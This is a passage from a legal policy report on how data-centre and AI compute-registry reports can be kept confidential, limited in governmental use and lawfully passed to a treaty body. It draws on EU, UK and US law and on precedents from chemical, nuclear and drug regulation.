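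The preamble to the final regulation bases the clause on two provisions of the directive. The first requires member states to make operators publish information about their own data centres, except where EU or national law protects it as a business secret or as confidential. The second provides for a database that is public at an aggregated level. The Commission concluded from these that it had to keep all the reported figures confidential.

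That conclusion does not follow. An exception for business secrets makes sense only if some of the information is not secret, and under the same preamble, operators are still expected to publish the figures that officials must withhold. If operators published them, residents would not need the database. But *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water* (Hale, 2026) reported in October that most data centres still would not disclose their water and electricity use.

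### Commercial confidentiality and the right to know about emissions

Article 5(5) refers to exceptions in two older laws, and neither exception is absolute. Under Article 4(2) of Regulation 1049/2001, which governs requests to EU institutions, an institution refuses access if release would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Article 4(2)(d) of Directive 2003/4, which governs environmental information held by national authorities, allows them to withhold commercial information that is confidential by law, but they must read the exception narrowly and weigh the public interest in each case. In 2010 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in a Dutch dispute over pesticide residues that authorities must weigh the public interest for every request, even if the legislature has set general criteria for doing so.

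The rules are even stricter for information on emissions into the environment, which national authorities may not withhold on grounds of commercial confidentiality. A 2006 regulation puts EU institutions under nearly the same rule. Both laws carry out the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that the EU joined in 2005. It gives people the right to obtain environmental information, to take part in environmental decisions and to go to court over either. The Commission cannot use a delegated regulation to override a treaty that binds the EU or laws that the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers have adopted.

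Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees the Aarhus Convention, could not recall a comparable case in two decades. Luc Lavrysen, a former president of Belgium's Constitutional Court, called the blanket clause a clear violation. Kristina Irion, who teaches information law at the University of Amsterdam, objected to a "sweeping presumption of confidentiality". She wants officials to decide case by case which information to protect.

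The scholars' objection to blanket secrecy is sound, but it is less clear which figures the emissions rule would make public. The database has no entry for carbon dioxide. The closest is the energy supplied by backup generators, from which a reader could estimate their exhaust. The amount of water taken from a river is environmental information but does not concern emissions, so an operator's commercial interests could still outweigh the public interest in disclosing it. Grid electricity causes emissions, but mostly at power stations elsewhere. In two 2016 judgments, also about pesticides, the Court of Justice interpreted "emissions" broadly enough to include foreseeable releases, but refused to extend the term to all information with some link to emissions.

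Heat could matter most for a compute registry. EU law on industrial pollution counts heat released into air or water as an emission, and chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. The heat a site releases is therefore roughly its total energy use minus the heat it passes on for reuse, and the database holds both figures. If a court applied the emissions rule to data-centre heat, a requester could obtain a site's energy use and estimate its chip count from it.

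The Commission could argue that Article 5(5) only creates a presumption of confidentiality. EU courts allow institutions to apply such presumptions to whole categories of documents, such as merger files, as long as the requester can try to rebut them. The clause would then class the figures as commercial but leave the public-interest test and the emissions rule in place. That would probably make it lawful, though it would protect operators less than Microsoft and DigitalEurope wanted. The 2025 email suggests that the Commission does not read the clause this way, because it told national authorities about a duty of secrecy, not a presumption.

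In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament wrote to Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, asking her to delete the clause. Joyner and Schmidt (2026) report in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* that the members cited the ten scholars and criticised the 2025 email for failing to balance commercial confidentiality against the public interest. The Commission was then revising the regulation and had signalled that it would keep the clause largely intact.

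### How many sites have reported

Sources close to the matter told Schmidt and Joyner that the Commission also worries that operators might stop reporting, even though the law requires it, if it published each site's figures. But by April 2026 only 36% of eligible data centres, or about 770 sites, had reported. That implies that more than 1,300 of roughly 2,100 eligible sites had not. The secrecy clause had been in force since before the first deadline, so it was not enough to get them to report.

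The Commission considered only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable. If the errors are spread evenly across sites, the EU has reliable data on fewer than 30% of the data centres that should report.

More recent totals also look incomplete. *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Commission figures for 2025 of 20.7 terawatt-hours of electricity and more than 8 million cubic metres of water. The December 2023 draft put EU data centres' electricity use in 2018 at 76.8 terawatt-hours, almost four times as much. The older estimate includes sites too small to report, but missing reports probably explain much of the difference. Stanciuc also gives growth rates of 26% for electricity and 52% for water, though some of that growth may come from sites reporting for the first time.

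The European Commission's March 2026 draft revision, *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), is meant to improve the data without opening it to the public. The reporting form would warn operators about likely errors, and national authorities would have until 15 August each year to check the reports from their territory. The Commission left open whether to require audits later. These checks matter more when the reports are secret, because local residents and researchers cannot compare the figures with building permits and point out mistakes.

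### What the public will learn from the rating label

On 21 September 2026 the European Commission published the finished scheme as its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). Parliament and the Council then had two months to scrutinise it, according to Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme*. Every reporting data centre gets a public electronic label with grades from A to G, like the one on a refrigerator. The law firm Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) gives 15 August 2027 as the deadline for the first labels, which will be valid for a year.

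The energy grade depends on a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = energy used by the whole site ÷ energy used by its computing equipment

A site that used no energy for cooling and other overheads would score 1. Grade A requires a score of 1.15 or less, and anything above 1.9 is a G. The water grade depends on how many litres of water the site uses per kilowatt-hour its computing equipment consumes, from 0.1 or less for an A to more than 1 for a G.

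The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026), which accompanied the March draft, list what the label would show. The table compares this with what operators report.

| Subject | In the operator's report | On the public label |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, owner, operator, contact details | Name and operator |
| Location | Municipality, which the draft replaces with a larger statistical region | The same region |
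| Power demand | Kilowatts | A size category, the highest being everything above 10 megawatts |
| Energy use | Kilowatt-hours, for the site and for its computing equipment | Grade from A to G |
| Water use | Cubic metres | Grade from A to G |
| Renewable energy | Kilowatt-hours from each type of source | Each type's share of total energy |
| Waste heat | Amount reused and average temperature | Whether the site is equipped to supply heat |
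| Backup generators | Kilowatt-hours | Nothing |
| Servers | Computing and storage capacity | Nothing |

A revision in July added nuclear power to the label, according to Linklaters, but kept the grading scales.

The European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) lists comparison between data centres in the same region as one of the scheme's aims, and grades make efficiency easy to compare. Residents can learn much less from them about the burden on the local grid. With a PUE of 1.15, the imaginary 100-megawatt site would get an A and draw 115 megawatts at full load. A site with 12 megawatts of computing equipment and a PUE of 1.3 would get a C, although it would draw only 15.6 megawatts. Both labels would show the same size category.

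The label could also disclose more than the Commission intends. Suppose the owner of the 100-megawatt site has announced a contract for 250 gigawatt-hours of wind power a year, all for this site, and the label shows that such contracts cover 25% of the site's total energy use. The site must then use 1,000 gigawatt-hours a year, an average draw of about 114 megawatts. An A grade means that the computing equipment accounts for at least 99 of those megawatts. If the site runs near full load, a competitor could estimate that it holds between about 57,000 and 66,000 chips, a narrower range than satellite images usually allow.

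The March draft rewrites Article 5(5) to make the labels lawful. The new text exempts information on the label from commercial confidentiality, but only "in the form in which it appears on the label", so the public could learn that a site has a B for energy but not the exact ratio. The draft also exempts data centres that exclusively support defence or civil protection from all reporting. Omitting those sites is acceptable in an energy database, but a treaty body that wanted to rule out secret training runs could not ignore them.

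Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch non-profit newsroom, has challenged both the clause and the label. Its reporters requested the full set of figures in all 27 member states and a sample from the Commission for *Data Centre Silence* (2026). At the end of September 2026, the newsroom filed a complaint with the committee that reviews compliance with the Aarhus Convention. Its *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) argues that the Commission is violating all three of the convention's rights, because people cannot take part in a decision about a data centre, or challenge one in court, without knowing how much water and electricity the site uses. According to Stanciuc, the complaint also argues that no technical obstacle forced the Commission to publish ratios instead of consumption.

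The committee was due to decide in November 2026 whether the complaint is admissible. It cannot annul an EU law, but it can find a violation and recommend changes, and the countries that belong to the convention can endorse its findings. Requesters could also use a finding against the EU to support their case in court.

### The United Kingdom

British authorities handle most requests under the Freedom of Information Act 2000 and requests for environmental information under the Environmental Information Regulations 2004. Scotland has similar laws for its own authorities. These provisions matter most for a compute registry:

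| Provision | What it protects | Can the public interest override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 27 of the Act | Relations with other states and international organisations, and information they supplied in confidence | Yes |
| Section 41 | Information from outside the authority, if its release would be an actionable breach of confidence | Only through the public-interest defence in the law of confidence |
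| Section 43 | Trade secrets, and information whose release would or would be likely to harm commercial interests | Yes |
| Section 44 | Information that another law forbids the authority to release | No |
| Regulation 12(5)(e) of the Regulations | Commercial information that is confidential by law, to protect a legitimate economic interest | Yes, and it does not apply to information on emissions |

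An operator that had reported its chip count could rely on section 41 or section 43, much as an American company would use Exemption 4. Section 41 has a similar gap, since it does not cover a count that the authority's own inspector made. Section 44 works like Exemption 3, so a registry law with its own prohibition on disclosure would give firmer protection. Section 27 would help protect papers that a treaty body or another state had sent to the United Kingdom in confidence.

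However, a prohibition in a registry law would not justify refusing a request for environmental information, because regulation 5(6) overrides any law that would prevent disclosure under the Regulations. An authority could therefore use section 44 to withhold a chip count, but to withhold data on water use or generator exhaust it would need an exception in the Regulations. It is unclear exactly which information counts as environmental, because British courts interpret the term broadly. In 2017 the Court of Appeal applied it to a review of the communications and data side of the national smart-meter programme. A requester could argue that a chip count is environmental too, since it largely determines how much electricity a site uses. Parliament could pass an Act that expressly overrides the Regulations, but the Aarhus Convention would still bind the United Kingdom.

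### Secrecy for the whole record or for each field

The EU clause protects the whole record, so operators know in advance that officials will withhold everything, and no official has to judge whether a harmless-looking figure would reveal a secret when combined with others. But anyone who wants one environmental figure has to challenge the entire clause. If a court struck it down, server capacity would lose its special protection along with water use, and officials would have to justify each refusal under the ordinary exceptions.

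A registry law could instead set a disclosure rule for each field. The list of secret entries suggested for an American statute would carry little risk in Europe too, because chip counts, tenants and similar entries reveal little directly about the environment. The law could make data on generator emissions and water use public from the start. Irion's approach, in which officials judge each request on its merits, is fairer to requesters but leaves companies unsure what will stay secret. Field rules would settle most requests in advance, but not all, because officials must still weigh the public interest whenever someone asks for environmental information.

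Electricity use is environmental information, but it is also commercially revealing. Withholding it protects little at very large sites, which satellites can already measure. For smaller sites, publishing a range would be a reasonable compromise, provided the ranges are narrower than the EU's. The EU's highest category includes both a site with about 6,300 chips and one with more than 570,000.

The drafter should also avoid relying only on commercial interests to justify secrecy, as Article 5(5) does, because the emissions rule defeats that ground. Both EU laws and the British Regulations have other exceptions, for public security, defence and international relations, which the emissions rule does not remove. These would suit the address of a small site or details of its backup equipment, as long as officials could explain the danger of disclosure. In the EU, the clause should also be in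 a law that Parliament and the Council adopt, so that nobody can argue that the Commission exceeded its powers.

Finally, the energy reports and the chip declarations could go into separate databases under separate rules, so that a successful request for one would not expose the other. The national authority would still need access to both, because a site's electricity bill is one of the simplest checks on the number of chips it has declared.

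## Limiting what the government itself may do with the data

Freedom-of-information exemptions only let an agency refuse requests from the public. Limits on the government's own use of a report have to come from other laws. Without them, an official who compares a site's electricity bill with its declared chip count, which is the sort of work a registry exists for, could also send the chip count to a tax auditor. Lawyers call a rule against reusing data for a new purpose "purpose limitation".

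### How a report can travel between offices

American law favours sharing data between federal agencies. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, an agency that has put the same questions to ten or more people or companies may pass the answers to another agency, unless this is inconsistent with another law. The Act would cover a registry with ten operators. The Department of Justice relied on it in 1981 when it read the secrecy clause for export data as allowing transfers within the government. A House committee report had explained that a ban on publication does not normally prevent such transfers. To prevent them, a law must prohibit sharing between agencies, or disclosure to anyone outside the agency that collected the data.

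Secrecy rules still apply after data is transferred, so staff at the receiving agency face the same penalties for leaks, but the rules don't stop the agency from using the data against a company. An antitrust investigator, for example, could use chip counts to decide whom to investigate. Leaving transfers to the judgement of the Secretary of Commerce would do little to prevent this, because the President can direct the Secretary. President Carter used that power to have export data sent routinely to law-enforcement and intelligence agencies.

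*Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) traces official promises of secrecy to the late nineteenth century, when statisticians wanted to assure firms that tax collectors, regulators, congressional investigators and competitors would not see their answers. An AI company would have similar concerns about a compute registry. A tax office could compare the company's chip count with the equipment it writes off against tax, and an antitrust office could use the counts to argue that the company controls too much of the market for computing power. An export-enforcement office could ask what happened to 500 chips that were in last year's report but not in this year's.

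People around the registry also pose risks. A contractor who maintains the database, or an academic who advises the office, might work for a competitor of a reporting company. If a company displeased politicians, they could threaten it with an investigation based on its own reports. In the 1920s, the chair of a congressional committee threatened to subpoena figures on individual car makers from Ethelbert Stewart, the Commissioner of Labor Statistics. Stewart reportedly replied that he would burn the figures first.

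### What the Trade Secrets Act forbids

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905), which companies cite when they sue to block a release, bars federal officers and employees from disclosing business information "in any manner or to any extent not authorized by law". The Act covers trade secrets, operations, apparatus, confidential statistical data, profits and expenditures, among other things. A chip count or a wiring plan would probably qualify. Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal.

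The Act prohibits disclosure but not use, so officials who already hold a report can use it against the company that filed it. The Act also permits disclosures "authorized by law", which is a wide exception. In 1981 the Department of Justice read it to cover disclosures made in response to a subpoena or a request from a congressional committee with jurisdiction, or under a general power to share information such as the one in the Paperwork Reduction Act. The department added that it was unsettled whether the Act applies to transfers within the government.

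Convictions are hard to obtain because prosecutors must prove that the official knew the disclosure was forbidden, according to *Protection Of Government Property*, a section of the Department of Justice's criminal law manual. The Act also covers few people outside the civil service. For example, it names private-sector employees assigned to an agency under one exchange programme, but not the staff of ordinary contractors. A registry law would have to name contractors and advisers itself.

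### St. Regis and the copies in the filing cabinet

Census law is stricter because it restricts use as well as disclosure. Under *13 USC 9*, the Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, may use census answers only for statistics. In the late 1950s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, asked to see some companies' census answers. Ed Goldfield, an assistant director at the bureau, refused. He suggested that the FTC copy a blank census form, put its own name on it and send it to the companies.

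Anderson and Seltzer quote Goldfield's later account of why this did not satisfy the FTC. Its staff thought companies had answered the census honestly because they had been promised secrecy, and would be less candid with a regulator. The promise therefore helped make the forms valuable as evidence.

The FTC then discovered that many companies kept copies of their forms, as the bureau had advised. It demanded the copies from several companies, including St. Regis Paper, which it was investigating over its purchases of other firms. By April 1960 St. Regis had handed over everything except copies of its 1958 census reports, and it went to court to withhold those and to contest fines of $100 a day. Another appeals court had already sided with Beatrice Foods in a similar dispute.

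In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled for the FTC. They held that the secrecy rule bound only Commerce Department officials and did not protect the information itself, and that assurances from the President and the Census Bureau could not extend the statute. Justice Black dissented, noting that the form had promised companies that nobody would use their answers for "taxation, investigation, or regulation". In his view, the promise bound the whole government.

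The majority noted that Congress could change the law, and Congress did so ten months later, in October 1962. Since then, no other part of the government has been allowed to require a company to hand over its copies of census reports. The copies are immune from legal process, and nobody may use them as evidence without the company's consent.

A registry law should protect companies' own copies of their reports in the same way, but not the invoices and purchase orders behind them. If it protected those records too, a company could put evidence out of an investigator's reach by including it in a report. The 1962 amendment avoids this problem because the FTC can still request the same facts itself.

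### A ban on every use except statistics

The 1962 amendment covered only the census. Other agencies often protected their data with little more than a printed promise, which did not always hold. The Bureau of Mines told oil companies that it would show their figures only to defence agencies unless they agreed to wider disclosure. After petrol prices rose in the Suez crisis, Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked for all the Interior Department's petroleum files. The bureau's director objected, but in September 1957 his superiors gave in. In 1991 the Justice Department decided that the government's energy statistics agency had to give company figures to any federal agency that requested them for official use, including law enforcement.

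The U.S. Congress' *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002* (CIPSEA) is a general law that restricts what agencies may do with data they collect exclusively for statistics and under a pledge of confidentiality. An agency may not disclose such data in identifiable form for any use other than statistics unless the respondent gives informed consent. The forbidden uses include release under the Freedom of Information Act and "any administrative, regulatory, law enforcement, adjudicatory, or other purpose" that affects the rights or benefits of a particular respondent. The U.S. Code's *44 U.S.C. § 3571 Findings* states that agencies' pledges assure respondents that no agency will use the data against them.

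CIPSEA's penalties are much heavier than those of the Trade Secrets Act. Wilful disclosure under CIPSEA is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. The penalties cover an agency's agents as well as its employees, provided they have sworn to observe the limits, so they can apply to contractors.

Anderson and Seltzer doubt that even CIPSEA would withstand sustained pressure if the public purpose were important enough. Congress can also repeal any limit it has set. From March 1942 until 1947, it suspended census secrecy so that the Commerce Secretary could give companies' records to any agency that needed them for the war.

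### Keeping reports out of lawsuits

A private opponent might also want to use a data centre owner's registry report in court, for example a tenant who thought the owner had exaggerated the centre's capacity. The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme, which handles reports under the Homeland Security Act of 2002, limits this kind of use. The Congressional Research Service (2003), Congress's research arm, says that President Bush's proposal for the Act only exempted information on vulnerabilities from requests by the public. A House committee then added several protections that industry had requested, including a limit on use in lawsuits.

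The U.S. Code (2024) bars government authorities and private parties from using the information "directly" in a civil action without the submitter's written consent, as long as the submitter acted in good faith. The word "directly" seems to let a lawyer use a report as a lead and prove the case from other documents. The rule covers only civil actions, so it would not keep a report out of a criminal trial.

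The U.S. Code excludes compulsory reports from the programme, but Congress could copy the clause on lawsuits into a registry law. The copied clause should exempt the government's own suits against operators that break the registry's rules.

### The tax agency's data and immigration enforcement

Tax law lists the permitted uses of taxpayer information, including some for enforcement, and attaches conditions to each. A registry law might do the same. Congress imposed strict conditions on sharing after the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of taxpayers' information, according to Raymond (2026) in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*. Section 6103(i)(2) of the tax code permits use of the information in investigating crimes unrelated to tax. The investigating agency must supply the taxpayer's name and address. The recipients must be "personally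 and directly engaged" in the investigation or a related proceeding, and may use the information only for that purpose.

In 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to share data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), ICE asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS returned 47,289, about 90% of them after matching a name and a taxpayer number without comparing the address ICE had supplied with its own records. ICE only had to include a five- or nine-digit number in the address field, so some requests succeeded even though the address read "Unknown Address". One ICE employee received all the results.

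The courts have treated the agreement differently from the way the IRS carried it out. In February 2026 the D.C. Circuit (2026) declined to block the agreement. The statute lets the IRS disclose an address in response to a valid request, and the judges would not add a limit on mass requests that Congress had not written. But a district judge had already stopped the sharing in November 2025, in a separate case about how the IRS handled the requests. The judge's *CTR v IRS Opinion* (2025) found that the IRS had broken the statute and abandoned its policy of strict confidentiality without acknowledging or explaining the change.

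The D.C. Circuit upheld that order on 8 September 2026. It found that the procedure neither required a real address nor restricted the data to people working on the case. FedScoop quotes the court's warning that officials face "steep civil and criminal consequences" for wilful disclosure. In February 2026 a judge in Massachusetts had separately forbidden ICE to use the addresses it already held. The government appealed, and at the October hearing the appeals judges suggested that its argument would expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

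The tax code's specific conditions gave judges much more to enforce than a clause allowing sharing "in the national interest" would have. But the first order came only after the IRS had sent the addresses, and ICE was free to use them for about half a year. A compute registry could prevent such a disclosure more easily than a tax agency could, because it would hold records on thousands of sites at most, so officials could read every request before answering it.

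### Permitted uses for a registry that enforces rules

The main objection to statistical secrecy is that a compute registry exists to enforce rules. If an operator hides chips or carries out a forbidden training run, the government must be able to use the operator's reports against it. CIPSEA would prohibit that, and it would also prevent inspectors from using a company's chip list to decide which chips to check. This is a decisive reason not to copy CIPSEA whole, but it is not a reason to give every other regulator access.

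In 1962 Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, argued for opening the original census forms to antitrust officials. He told Congress that law enforcement should not become a game of "blind man's buff" between departments of the same government. His argument has some merit for AI, because a few companies own most of the chips. But antitrust officials can demand information under their own powers, as Goldfield told the FTC. Without registry data, they would work more slowly and might miss some cases. That seems acceptable if confidentiality makes declarations to the treaty body more reliable, though how much it improves reporting is uncertain.

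The middle course is to list the permitted uses and forbid all others. The U.S. Code (2015) had suitable wording in a law on cyber-threat information, which barred federal agencies from receiving, keeping or using the information for any purpose not on its list. There is a precedent for compulsory reports too. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 generally bars regulators from using information they obtained solely through its reports against the company that filed them. A list for a compute registry might look like this:

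| Who wants firm-level data | Access |
|---|---|
| Registry staff checking reports | Yes |
| Officials enforcing the treaty's limits | Yes |
| The treaty body | Yes, for the fields the law names |
| Export-enforcement officials | Only for identified chips that they suspect someone has diverted |
| Criminal prosecutors | Only with a court order, for listed crimes such as espionage |
| Tax and antitrust officials | No; they can use their own powers |
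| Private litigants | No |

Export enforcement is the hardest use of the data to limit. Smuggled chips could end up in the kind of secret cluster that the treaty is meant to prevent, so banning this use completely would protect conduct the registry should expose. But if officials could search the whole registry for any export violation, companies would have to treat every report as evidence in a future case. Limiting investigators to the records of specific, identified chips would let them trace a suspicious shipment without browsing the whole registry. The law should also bar other agencies from receiving the data, because a ban on publication alone would still let agencies share it under the Paperwork Reduction Act.

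The registry should log who opened each entry, when and for what purpose, and an auditor outside the office should read the log. A log of the IRS transfer would have shown tens of thousands of records going to one person. Officials may prefer to keep such transfers quiet. In 1958, during the dispute over the oil companies' files, a budget official wrote that "the fewer people who know about this Interior case the better". The auditor should therefore report to the legislature, and affected companies should be notified. A judge could delay that notice during a criminal investigation.

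Separating the registry from other regulators would make these limits easier to keep. The 2024 American proposal would have sent reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also investigates export violations. A registry there would need its own staff and computer system, and its head would need legal authority to refuse colleagues' requests for data. In the early 1900s, the Secretary of Commerce and Labor ordered the census director to show manufacturers' forms to another bureau in the same department. The director refused, and the President's cabinet backed him. The director of the Bureau of Mines had no such support in 1957. The law could forbid the Secretary to order a transfer outside the list and let the affected company sue to stop one, so that the outcome depends less on political backing.

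## Finding the legal basis to pass firm-level data to a treaty body

An official who is legally allowed to see a company's chip count may still commit a crime by sending it to an international organisation. Secrecy laws normally prohibit sending such data abroad unless the legislature has made an exception. A state that has promised to declare its data centres therefore needs a law that permits or requires the transfer. US laws on chemical and nuclear inspections provide two models for such a law, and drug regulators share trade secrets abroad under a third.

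### Why a duty of secrecy stops data at the border

Suppose the Department of Commerce holds the report of the imaginary 100-megawatt data centre, and an official emails the centre's count of 57,000 chips to a treaty body. The Trade Secrets Act forbids disclosures "not authorized by law" and has no general exception for international organisations. The Paperwork Reduction Act does not authorise the disclosure either, because its data-sharing provisions apply only between federal agencies.

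The President can lift one of the two existing secrecy clauses that could cover chip reports, and the Secretary of Commerce can lift the other. Either decision would probably provide a legal basis for a transfer, since neither clause limits who may receive the data. But a later President or Secretary could decide the opposite, so other states could not count on receiving the next declaration.

In some countries, the treaty itself could be the law that authorises the transfer. Dutch courts, for example, can apply a treaty provision directly if it is precise enough. In the United Kingdom, a treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament passes an Act. The United States is in between. In Medellín v. Texas (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty can bind the country internationally without being enforceable as domestic law, and that the President alone cannot give such a treaty domestic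 force. A treaty that only required each state to adopt the necessary measures would most likely need a statute.

Implementing a treaty by statute can take years. The Chemical Weapons Convention has bound the United States since April 1997, but Congress passed the implementing Act only in October 1998, and the President did not assign the work of writing the rules until June 1999. The U.S. Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access, took longer. The United States signed it in June 1998, and Congress implemented it in December 2006, in Title II of *109th Congress Public Law 401*. In February 2008, President Bush ordered agencies to issue regulations, according to the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty—United States Additional Protocol Implementation*.

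A ten-year delay would be worse for AI chips, because many of those in use when states signed would be obsolete before anyone declared them. States could avoid the delay by having their statutes ready before they ratify.

### Four routes

| Route | Who decides on each transfer | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statute that commands transfer | Nobody, because the legislature has already decided | Other states can rely on it | Officials cannot easily stop if the recipient proves careless |
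| A statute that permits transfer case by case | A minister or agency head | Officials can check the recipient and the need each time | Declarations may be late or selective |
| An agreement between agencies | Agency staff, within its terms | It is quick to write and easy to update | It cannot authorise what a statute forbids |
| The firm's consent | The firm | It needs little or no new law | A firm with something to hide will refuse |

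A state can combine these approaches. It might require the transfer of a basic declaration, permit officials to send more when the treaty body asks, and specify the file formats in an agreement.

### The chemical weapons statute

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare civilian plants as well as weapons, so it is the nearest precedent for declaring privately owned data centres. It sorts the chemicals it covers into three schedules, with those closest to weapons in Schedule 1. In the U.S. Code's *Prohibition relating to low concentrations of Schedules 2 and 3 chemicals*, Congress exempted companies from reporting any substance that contains less than 10% of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80% of a Schedule 3 chemical. A registry law would similarly exempt data centres with fewer than a minimum number of chips.

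The secrecy rules are in section 6744 of the same title. It first bars the release of confidential business information under FOIA. The bar covers both what companies report and what the government has "otherwise acquired", so it protects a figure that an inspector wrote down, which Exemption 4 might not protect.

The section then provides that information "shall be disclosed" to the OPCW's Technical Secretariat (its staff) or to other states parties, in accordance with the Convention and particularly its annex on confidentiality. Officials do not have to find that the transfer is in the national interest, and the section does not require them to warn the company or give it a hearing. The reference to the Convention protects the company, because the requirement would not cover a transfer that the Convention did not provide for.

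Companies have more say when the government wants to disclose information for other reasons. Under section 6744, the government must disclose information if it finds that doing so is in the national interest. It must normally give 30 days' notice, hear any objection and announce its decision at least 10 days before disclosure. It can skip the notice if national security or law enforcement requires it to. The notice goes to whoever submitted the information and to anyone else it concerns. Such a rule would benefit a data centre's tenants, whom the 1987 executive order leaves out.

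Two more exceptions open the data to other parts of the US government. A congressional committee with jurisdiction can obtain it if the chair or senior minority member asks in writing. Agencies must also receive it for enforcement of the chemical weapons law "or any other law". A registry that copied this wording would have to give chip counts to tax and antitrust officials, which a list of permitted uses should prevent. Drafters should copy the requirement to transfer data but leave out the enforcement exception.

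The section makes it a crime for officials to disclose information to an unauthorised person, at home or abroad, but only if the opening bar prohibits the disclosure. Read literally, that bar concerns public requests under FOIA, so a defendant who privately passed a file to a foreign company could argue that the bar did not apply. A registry law should forbid all disclosure and then list the exceptions.

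### From the company's form to The Hague

Commerce Department regulations in Part 718 of Title 15 implement section 6744. The original version, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*, defines confidential business information with a list that includes prices, research data, plant designs and anything that would identify the type or quantity of chemicals a plant uses or makes. The last entry covers any other trade secret that qualifies under Exemption 4. In a compute registry, the equivalent of chemical types and quantities would be chip models and counts.

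The agency, now the Bureau of Industry and Security, has also marked the fields on its declaration forms that ask for confidential information. Nearly all fields on the Schedule 1 forms are marked, while the form for chemicals outside the schedules has no marked fields. Information in marked fields is automatically confidential. To protect anything else, such as an attachment, a company must usually identify the information in a cover letter and explain how disclosure would likely cause competitive harm. A company that forgets to do this could expose an attached diagram, but not the production figures in the marked fields.

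The government classifies the information in a declaration before sending it. OPCW rules set three levels, "restricted", "protected" and "highly protected", and American policy is to mark all facility information in declarations as "protected". Officials mark secrets that a company reveals during an inspection as either "protected" or "highly protected". They can also cover or remove secrets that the inspectors do not need to see.

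The OPCW can pass some confidential information from a declaration to other states parties that request it, and they must store it according to its confidentiality level. A similar arrangement would be harder to accept for AI, because a rival government could request an American developer's chip counts, or the United States could request a Chinese developer's, and each government has companies that would like to see the figures. A compute statute should therefore treat the treaty body and its member states as separate recipients, rather than naming them in a single phrase as Section 6744 does.

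### The nuclear statute and its security exclusion

Title II of the 2006 law authorises the President to carry out the Additional Protocol, which sets out what to declare. That gives officials the authority they need. But Title II has no sentence like the "shall be disclosed" in the chemical statute, so a company has to read the Protocol to learn which of its figures officials may send.

Title II also has a one-sentence secrecy clause that exempts from FOIA everything the government acquires under the Act or the Protocol. The export clause that failed in court in the 1970s also covered all the information collected under a law, but it let officials release information when they saw fit. Title II's clause does not, so it should have a better chance of qualifying under Exemption 3.

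The rules on inspections also protect companies. Unless the Protocol requires it, inspections may not cover prices, research, personnel files or most financial and sales data. Staff of the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal workplace-safety agencies may not join a visit to a private site. The U.S. Congress thus spared companies the worry that an official who came along to help might notice an unrelated violation.

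The statute's most distinctive feature is its national-security exclusion. According to the U.S. Code, the government may not declare any current or former Defense or Energy Department site that has direct national security significance. It also may not give the IAEA information with direct national security significance about any site associated with those departments' activities, and the Act does not permit anyone to send classified information. At least 60 days before the first declaration, the President had to give Congress a list of the sites to be declared and certify that every agency with a security interest had examined each one. The same rule applies to adding or removing a site.

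The exclusion does little harm to nuclear verification because the United States is a recognised nuclear-weapon state. It accepted the Protocol voluntarily, to encourage others, and nobody relies on its declarations to prove that it has no weapons. Under a compute treaty, however, other states would mainly want to know whether the largest AI powers were keeping to the treaty's limits. If each power could omit any site it considered important to its security, a defence ministry could carry out a forbidden training run at a site that no inspector knew about.

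Even so, no major power is likely to join without some exclusion. The exclusion would do less damage if it covered particular facts rather than whole sites. A state could withhold the address of a military data centre but still count its chips and answer questions about them, much like the "logical" location that Harack and colleagues describe. The 60-day review could also work for AI. A new chip count at a listed site would not trigger a review, but opening a new site would, so the treaty's deadlines would have to allow for it.

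### How the FDA shares trade secrets

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shares some trade secrets with foreign governments, though no treaty compels it to. Federal law forbids officials to reveal manufacturers' secret methods and processes, but in 2012 Congress amended the U.S. Code to let the agency share such information with those governments under strict conditions.

First, the FDA's commissioner must certify that the foreign government has "the authority and demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets, and cannot delegate this decision. The two governments then need a written agreement in which the recipient promises not to disclose the information until the company gives written permission or the US health secretary declares a relevant public health emergency.

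Even with a certified partner, the FDA can share information about an inspection only if the foreign government has its own authority to obtain that information, or the FDA reasonably believes it does. The agreement must also limit the information's use to civil regulation. The FDA can share other trade secrets only to assist or prompt an investigation, when it has reasonable grounds to think that a drug is likely enough to cause serious harm or death.

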